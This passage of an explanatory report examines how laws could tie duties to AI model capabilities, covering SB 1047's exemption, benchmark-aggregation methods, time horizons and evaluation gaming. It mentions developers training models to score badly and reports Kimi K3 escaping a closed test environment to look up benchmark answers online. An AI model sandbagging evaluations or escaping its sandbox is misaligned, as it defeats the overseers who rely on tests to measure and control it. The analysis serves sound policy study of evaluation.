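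A narrower option is the doctrine of wilful blindness. US courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This would cover a chief executive who cancels a hacking test after an engineer warns that the model will probably pass, but not a company that never tested and never suspected anything. The doctrine also gives employees a reason to keep their suspicions out of emails.

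Under a presumption against untested models, the law treats a model as having the capability until its developer shows otherwise. This makes testing cheaper than not testing. On the same figures, a company that doesn't test must spend $40 million on safeguards, while one that tests expects to spend $10 million in total. However, harmless models must have unnecessary safeguards until someone pays for the tests that clear them, and the developer now wants a test that finds nothing. It might test half-heartedly or even train the model to score badly, so someone else would have to set or check the tests.

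Legislators could go further and make developers pay for any harm their models cause, however careful they were. Holmes thought such a rule might sometimes be the safest way to secure care, because courts can examine only so closely what precautions were possible. Company B would then gain nothing in court by staying ignorant. But it might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and it would face the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage was ten times its value or a thousand times.

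### California's exemption for models without hazardous capabilities

Early drafts of SB 1047 combined several of these remedies by letting a developer avoid most duties if it certified that its model had no hazardous capability. The March 2024 draft called this certification a "positive safety determination" and required developers to decide, before training, whether they could make one. The April amendments (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and made the decision optional.

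To qualify, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to allow a safety margin and consider how others might modify the model later. The developer made the first judgement, but the word "reasonably" meant a court could overrule it.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let a developer claim the exemption before or after training. The developer could claim it before training if the new model would be no more capable in general than one that already had an exemption, or than a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests and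 results that would justify an exemption. It then had to run those tests after training. For either claim, it had to send its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

The bill's duties applied to an untested model until its developer earned an exemption. But a developer that claimed an exemption before training never had to run the capability tests, even in a field where its model was stronger than the exempt model.

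Earlier drafts also required the new model to do worse on every relevant benchmark. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, warned that a literal reading of "all benchmarks" could make the result very noisy. Suppose a weaker model has a 10% chance of beating the stronger one by luck on each of 20 benchmarks. If those chances are independent, it would do worse on all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20), so most weaker models would fail to qualify. The June text dropped this requirement.

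#### What happened if the developer was wrong

Under the proposed SB 1047, a developer that made a good-faith error about an exemption still counted as complying if it reported the error and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* describes a developer that does both within 30 days as "fully in the clear". In the June text, though, the 30 days began when training ended, even if the developer discovered the error later.

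If the bill had covered Model B, as its May version would have, and Company B had claimed an exemption before training, the company's correction period would have ended on 9 February, three weeks before the release and almost four months before the researchers' report. Company B would then have had to show that its exemption was reasonable, because an unreasonable one gave no protection.

The bill was unusually specific about what made an exemption unreasonable. A developer had to take account of foreseeable risks and of foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by the new state office, or by a testing body that the Institute or the office cited. For example, if Company A had discovered by 1 March that tests without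 tools miss hacking ability, Company B's exemption would have been unreasonable. If nobody had discovered this before June, Company B would have had a good defence.

A court can apply this test more easily than it can decide what a prudent developer would have done, because it can look for evidence of what other developers had found. But the bill also counted unpublished findings, so Company B could have lost its exemption because of a weakness recorded only in Company A's confidential files.

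#### Too strict or too lenient

One objection to the exemption was that no honest developer could claim it, since nobody knows how to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards through prompts. Testers can partly address this by assuming the safeguards will fail and testing the model without them. The June draft also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

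*Thoughts on SB 1047* raised the opposite worry, that developers might get away with claiming exemptions after evaluating their models badly. It suggested in response that a developer that knows its evaluations were poor should have known there could be problems. On balance, the post supported the exemption because most models just above 10^26 FLOP would probably lack hazardous capabilities and the bill should not burden them.

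Amendments considered on 18 June removed the exemption, so developers would have to assess every covered model before using or releasing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes this as one of the changes that clarified and strengthened the bill. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that the change raised costs without improving safety. The committee answered general complaints about the bill's burdens by saying that only models costing more than $100 million to train were affected, and that their developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

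The post is probably right about the costs for a large, harmless model, whose developer could no longer qualify for an exemption from the bill. It is less convincing on safety, because removing the exemption also prevented developers from releasing a covered model without testing it.

### Whether developers can know what the law requires

Holmes wrote that any legal standard must in theory be capable of being known. US courts can strike down a law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, though they generally demand more precision from criminal laws than from business regulation. Developers facing a duty based on "hazardous capability" could complain that they cannot know in advance whether a court will think their model has such a capability.

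A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce similarly complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what SB 1047's performance clause meant in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed and asked who would determine which benchmarks counted.

Supporters of such laws can reply that "reasonable care" is vague too, and courts apply it every day. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to a later version of the bill, calls it "an extremely common legal standard" and points out that developers must already take reasonable care under ordinary accident law. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If Company B carelessly releases Model B and someone uses it to rob a bank, the bank could try to sue even without an AI law. The guide argues that SB 1047 would have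 clarified developers' existing obligations. By then the drafters had also removed the penalty for perjury, which weakened any argument that the bill needed the precision of a criminal law.

This is a good answer to a complaint about the word "reasonable" but a weaker one to a complaint about "capability". Jurors have experience of haystacks and roads, and judges have two centuries of cases to guide them, but jurors have no experience of testing an AI model and there are almost no cases about it. Accident cases also usually follow an injury, which shows at least that the danger was real. A capability-based duty applies before anyone is hurt, so the court has to rely on test results that experts may interpret differently.

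The June text of SB 1047 offered a partial solution. It required each developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them, and to specify in advance which test results would be good enough. The developer would in effect turn the broad standard into a rule for itself, and a court would only have to decide whether that rule was reasonable. Company B would know before training what it had to do, but not whether a court would later accept its choice of tests.

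A regulator could remove more of the doubt by publishing a test and treating a low score as evidence that the developer acted reasonably, unless someone proved otherwise. Holmes described the rule of the road similarly. He said that driving on the wrong side is strong evidence of negligence, but a driver may have a good excuse, and a driver on the correct side can still be careless. Company B could rely on Model B's score of 52 until the researchers published their report in June, after which a reasonable developer would know that the test had missed something.

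## Turning test results into a measure of capability

Company B's hacking test gave one score, which a court could compare with one pass mark. But a regulator that wants to know how capable a model is overall has results from dozens of tests, which differ in difficulty and often rank models differently. The regulator has to choose which tests to count, combine their results and set a threshold for the combined result.

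In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts to inform how the EU applies its AI Act. Two of them propose ways to turn test results into a legal classification. Both give the experts' opinions rather than the Commission's position, but they come closer than the laws and bills above to a capability threshold that a company could calculate for itself.

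### A weighted sum of four benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out to identify models with the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties under the Act. They suggest six benchmarks and work through an example with four:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
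- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, turns this shared tendency into a single score. The regulator first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average, m, and dividing by its spread, s. It then finds the weights, c, that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. A model with result xᵢ on benchmark i gets

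Score = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ.

For the 33 models in the example, Hobbhahn and colleagues' figures give

Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25,

where G, P, M and H are a model's results on GPQA-diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because its results are the least spread out. On the common scale, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so a simple average would give much the same ranking.

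The cut-off comes from a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration, which set the cut-off at 0.99. Nine models reached it: o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o itself. The 24 below it included Claude 3 Opus and the four models at the bottom of this table.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
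|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

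Mistral Large would have reached the cut-off with about three more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Even rounding can change whether a model reaches the cut-off. The published formula, with its multipliers rounded to two decimal places, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, which falls short even though its own performance defines the cut-off.

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they added random noise or left out benchmarks or models. Leaving out MMLU-Pro, for example, reversed the order of about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes. That conclusion is fair for a ranking, but a legal threshold depends on how the few models near it score. The smallest noise they added had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. Noise of that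 size typically moves a model's total by 0.13 (0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²)), more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

The data also have faults, and Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example only as a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer, so a regulator that applied the formula mechanically would have exempted it. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, has a mathematics result of 73.3%, slightly above o1-preview's 73.0%.

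The choice of reference model matters even more. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have reached the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator and recommend updating the threshold every six months. Everyone who applies the formula to the same results gets the same score, but setting the threshold still requires judgment.

### Rating tasks by difficulty

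Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the more basic question of whether a model counts as general-purpose under the Act. They object to averaging results across benchmarks because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A model that scores 60% on a hard test may be more capable than one that scores 90% on an easy test.

In their method, a language model first uses written rubrics to rate how much each of more than 16,000 questions demands of abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. For a given ability, testers then measure how often the model being tested succeeds at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. The model's level is the point at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 80% of reasoning questions at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5,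 its reasoning level is 4.

Burden and colleagues want to tie these levels to human performance, so that one person in 10^L could solve a task at level L. Legislators could then read a threshold of 3 as "a task that one person in a thousand can do". For the hardest tasks, researchers would have to extrapolate from easier ones, because they would need about 100,000 volunteers to confirm level 5 directly. They would also have to decide whether to compare models with the general public or with people who have relevant training.

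Each model gets several levels, and the regulator has to combine them. Suppose a model has levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 4. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product, is 3.3. The harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 2.5. If the cut-off is 3, the first two averages are above it and the third is below.

For the 15 real models that Burden and colleagues examined, the three averages never differed by more than 0.14, because most of the models had fairly even abilities. The cut-off mattered much more. With any of the three averages, eight models passed at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5. But the choice of average can still decide a close case. With a cut-off of 3.85, GPT-4o would pass on its arithmetic mean of 3.90 and fail on its harmonic mean of 3.84.

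Burden and colleagues favour a cut-off of 4.0 to capture the models people intuitively think of as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their table, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output passes with an arithmetic mean of 4.13. A regulator that chooses a cut-off to fit its intuitions should at least check which models meet it.

### Item response theory

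Exam designers have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

- θ (theta) is the candidate's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.
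- exp is the exponential function, so exp(x) means e^x.

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If a = 1, a candidate one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a candidate two units above has an 88% chance. Once researchers have estimated a and b from many candidates' results, they can work backwards from a score to an ability:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P/(1 − P)).

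#### Models A and B on three tests

Suppose Models A and B each take three tests of 100 questions, and all the questions in a test have the same a and b. The scores below are invented.

| Test | a | b | Model A's score | θ for Model A | Model B's score | θ for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | 0 | 88% | 1.99 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Coding | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.99 | 70% | 1.85 |
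| Hard science | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 46% | 1.92 |

Model B's coding score gives an ability estimate of 1 + ln(0.70/0.30) = 1.85. To combine the three estimates, a statistician would weight each one by a²P(1 − P), which measures how much a question reveals about ability. Model B's hard science estimate gets a weight of 0.99 (4 × 0.46 × 0.54) and its general knowledge estimate only 0.09, because most of the general knowledge questions were too easy to reveal much. The combined estimates are 2.00 for Model A and 1.93 for Model B.

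If a law sets the cut-off at 1.95, Company A has extra duties and Company B does not. But the standard error of each estimate is 1/√(100 × the sum of the weights), or about 0.09, so the 95% margin is 0.17 either way. Model A's ability could be from 1.83 to 2.17 and Model B's from 1.76 to 2.10. Testers would need about 1,200 questions per test to be confident that Model A is more capable than Model B.

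Here too, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Both companies have the duties if each must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the line, and neither does if the regulator must show that a model is above it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, treating a model's score on each one as its chance of success. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to be tested on all of them, because benchmarks shared by several models connect the results from the others. The method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, which also provided one of the estimates of training efficiency.

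The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A legislature could therefore set a threshold of 150, meaning "as capable as GPT-5". But the 15% difference between the two scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because different anchor values would give a different percentage.

In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula converts such scores back into expected test results. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes (the a in the formula).

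| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well between 140 and 150 but hardly at all between 164 and 166. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range, so a mixture of benchmarks is more useful than any single one.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score, so a law would have to specify whether the middle or an end of the interval counts. It would also have to specify a version of the index, because a model's score can change even when the model doesn't. Epoch AI periodically adds new results, and it estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Different organisations' versions may also differ. Anthropic's internal index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and its scores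 aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

### METR's time horizon

Most legislators can understand a day's work more easily than a score of 166. METR measures a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

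A model with a two-hour time horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) describes how it calculates the figure from about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes a person time t,

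P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

This is the formula from item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do the task instead of on AI results. The slope β is also specific to each model rather than each task, and describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

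METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. A law that set a threshold of eight hours would also have to specify the success rate.

#### How uncertain the horizon is

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

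METR also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

With a legal threshold of ten hours, the model would be above the threshold in the first row and below it in the other two. The second row is especially awkward for a law because the model's 50% horizon falls when its results improve. Removing failures on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

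Human working times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would matter for a speed limit like the one in SB 27, under which two tenfold gains could count as equal.

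*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models did worse on the tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

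METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones, so a longer horizon on its tasks may overstate what a model can do in a real job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from companies' internal use with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly.

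### When the tests become too easy

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines. When a paper described it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The tools may explain part of the rise, but the exam has gone from nearly impossible for models to mostly solved in less than two years.

The weighting formula shows why a saturated benchmark is a poor measure. For a given slope, the information from each question is proportional to P(1 − P), which is highest when a model gets half the questions right. At 74%, a question still provides 77% as much information as at 50%, so Humanity's Last Exam remains useful. At 98%, it provides only 8% as much, so testers need about 13 times as many questions for the same precision. Many of the answers still marked wrong at that score may be due to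 mistakes in the answer key.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. That threshold is late, because a question that models answer correctly 99% of the time provides about 4% as much information as one they answer correctly half the time. They thought HumanEval might have been saturated by May 2025, five months before their study came out.

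| Measure | What happens as tests saturate | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of benchmarks | Strong models bunch up below 4.90, the score for perfect results | Replace the benchmarks and recalculate the weights and cut-off |
| Rated tasks | Testers run out of tasks that a model fails half the time | Add harder tasks to the same scale, though checking them against people is difficult |
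| Epoch Capabilities Index | A model gets no score unless at least four of its results are between 10% and 90% | Add harder benchmarks and test enough models on both old and new ones |
| Time horizon | Intervals widen; METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable before its November update | Add longer tasks, which take people longer to complete and time |

Replacing a benchmark in the weighted sum creates a new scale, so a regulator can't directly compare scores from before and after the change. The other three measures are designed to keep the same scale when the tests change, so they suit a fixed legal threshold better, but only if researchers can link the new tests to the old ones accurately.

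### One dangerous skill in a general score

All four measures give a regulator some idea of how advanced a model is, but none directly measures whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank. In the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the single score accounts for 69% of the variation in the models' results on the four benchmarks, none of which tests dangerous skills. They also note that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities.

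Models can rank differently even on ordinary skills. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, but Lee found that it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering. The newer versions of both models top the general index, but Hong (2026) tested them on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

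Suppose Company B has trained Model B to be especially good at hacking. On a hacking test with a = 2 and b = 2, the model scores 80%, which gives θ = 2 + (1/2) × ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.69. Its general ability is 1.93. If the hacking test were one of 41 equally weighted tests, this strength would raise the model's average by less than 0.02. This increase is far smaller than the margin of error, and the model would still fall just short of the cut-off of 1.95.

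A regulator could instead build a separate scale for each danger, as Epoch AI does for software engineering and mathematics. Each scale would require several tests of the same skill and results from many models, and these will be harder to get for weapons than for coding. In another Joint Research Centre study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend using a general capability threshold to decide which models need costly safety tests. They would also test models intended for high-risk uses. If the general threshold were 2.1, Model B would skip the hacking test unless Company B had declared a high-risk use.

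## How capability scores go wrong and can be gamed

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the set-up. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it needed a special set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a law put the cut-off at 80%, OpenAI's duties would depend on which set-up the regulator used.

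### Which set-up counts

Testers run a model through a benchmark with a harness, software that gives the model each task and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses using an earlier version of Astra. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

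| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts, changes the score by up to 45 points on the standard set-up but has little effect on the adapted one.

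The adapted score is the better measure if a legal duty depends on what people can get a model to do with reasonable effort. OpenAI uses the same features in its own products and offers them to outside programmers, so an attacker could use them too. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

The standard set-up is more useful for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, considers general-purpose settings fair if the company didn't develop them for the test, all its customers can use them, and testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". That issue matters most under a rule like the EU's, which compares each model with the most advanced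 ones. Under a fixed threshold, a regulator could use a model's highest score from any set-up available to ordinary customers.

That rule still relies on someone finding the best set-up. The company usually knows best how to run its own model, and it will share that knowledge only if it wants a high score.

### Ability that the first tests missed

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that runs the model on the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest parts of the game record once that record passed 175,000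 characters.

OpenAI turned on two existing settings that fixed both problems. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Nobody had retrained the model, so a law that required new tests only after retraining would have missed the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below a 25% cut-off in the official test but above it when customers used the model. OpenAI could hardly have pleaded ignorance under the reasonable-developer wording, since ChatGPT already used these settings. It would have a much better excuse if a customer had invented a new technique a year after release. In that case it seems fairer for the duty to begin when the technique becomes known, so someone would have to keep testing old models.

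The other obvious remedy is a safety margin. A tester who measured 13.3% would have needed a margin of 25 percentage points to allow for what OpenAI found, and a margin that wide would also catch many harmless models.

OpenAI investigated because the low score was embarrassing. If a score of 25% had brought expensive duties, the company would have had little reason to look for the fault and even less to publish it.

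### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers leak into the training data, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out, which makes it look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test. It scores 20% + (80% × 40%) = 52%, so a duty that starts at a score of 50% would wrongly apply to it.

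Some models find the answers during the test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from a closed test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A regulator should discard that score, but the escape is evidence of an ability that might worry a regulator. Moonshot later gave competitors' models a zero on runs where they looked up the answers to a financial analysis test, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Maier calls the rule reasonable but notes that Moonshot benefited from applying it.

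The usual defence against gaming is to keep test questions hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks. According to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), MLCommons, an industry consortium, mixes public and private prompts in its safety tests.

Test questions are hard to keep secret once they are used, though. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. A company that faces costly duties because of a hidden test will also want to see the questions and check the marking, and a court may well let it. The regulator would then need new questions of the same difficulty.

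### Sampling error and the burden of proof

Even a secret, well-run test has a limited number of questions. Suppose a law sets a cut-off of 50% on a hard science test, and Model B answers 46 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 36% to 56%. The cut-off is inside that range, so the result doesn't establish whether Model B is above it.

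By the same formula, the whole interval is below 50% for a score of 40 or less and above 50% for a score of 60 or more. Scores from 41 to 59 are inconclusive, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Rule | Score that brings the duties | Result for Model B, with 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Company must show that its model is below the line | 41 or more | Duties apply |
| Score counts as it stands | 50 or more | No duties |
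| Regulator must show that the model is above the line | 60 or more | No duties |

Whichever side has the burden of proof, there will be many mistakes about models near the threshold. If Model B's true success rate is 46%, it will score 40 or less only about 13% of the time, so a company with the burden of proof will usually have duties that it shouldn't. If the regulator has the burden, the developer of a model with a true rate of 55% will escape those duties about 82% of the time. For a dangerous capability, unnecessary safeguards are probably the less serious mistake, but that is a judgement about harm and cost that legislators, not statisticians, have to make.

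A longer test reduces both kinds of error. If Model B kept scoring 46%, Company B would need about 600 questions to show that the model was below the line. That is practical for written questions but not for a test in which each task is a long cyberattack. TechInformed reports that British and American officials gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and it succeeded once. An exact calculation, which works better than the formula above for results near zero, gives a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45% for its success rate. One success is enough if the law covers any model that can complete the attack at all, but it is nearly useless if the law covers only models that succeed half the time.

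The formula also assumes that the result on each question is independent of the others. Suppose Model B's 100 questions come in 20 groups of five similar ones, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (4 × 0.5) = 3 times as large, and the interval widens to between 29% and 63%. No interval accounts for a leak or a bad harness. Those errors push the score in one direction, so adding questions narrows the interval around a wrong score.

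#### How to mark a refusal

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Suppose Model B completes 46 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 44 and refuses ten. Its score is 46% if refusals count as failures, 51% if the tester leaves them out (46 of 90) and 56% if they count as successes.

OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena considers this defensible but describes it as a choice about which error to prefer, though readers may take it for a technical detail. Counting refusals as successes suits a capability-based duty because users may get around the refusals. Testers can mostly avoid the problem of how to score refusals if the company gives them a version without safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested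 the US models with safeguards turned off in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a list of the points where companies make such choices, including when to stop testing, and to have companies explain each choice. Regulators could then see which company scores refusals differently from the rest, though they would still have to decide which method is right.

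### When a low score pays

Companies normally compete for high scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. The model scored 62.7% with an independent tester's standard set-up. If a score of 80% triggered costly duties, OpenAI could truthfully cite the lower score instead and point out that it came from the independent tester's set-up.

Much of the gaming under a capability-based duty would probably involve no false statements. A company already has a reason not to test, and if the law requires testing, it can still avoid testing thoroughly. On the standard set-up, choosing low reasoning effort instead of maximum would have cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 17.5%, and a company could defend that choice as a way to save time.

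Developers can exploit sampling error by reporting results selectively. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and its developer must get a score of 40 or less on 100 questions to be exempt. A single test would exempt the model about 3% of the time. If the developer runs 20 tests with different questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance of an exemption rises to 44%. Legislators can require developers to register each test before it starts and report every result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A developer could still describe its early runs as practice, so an inspector would need the computer logs to find them.

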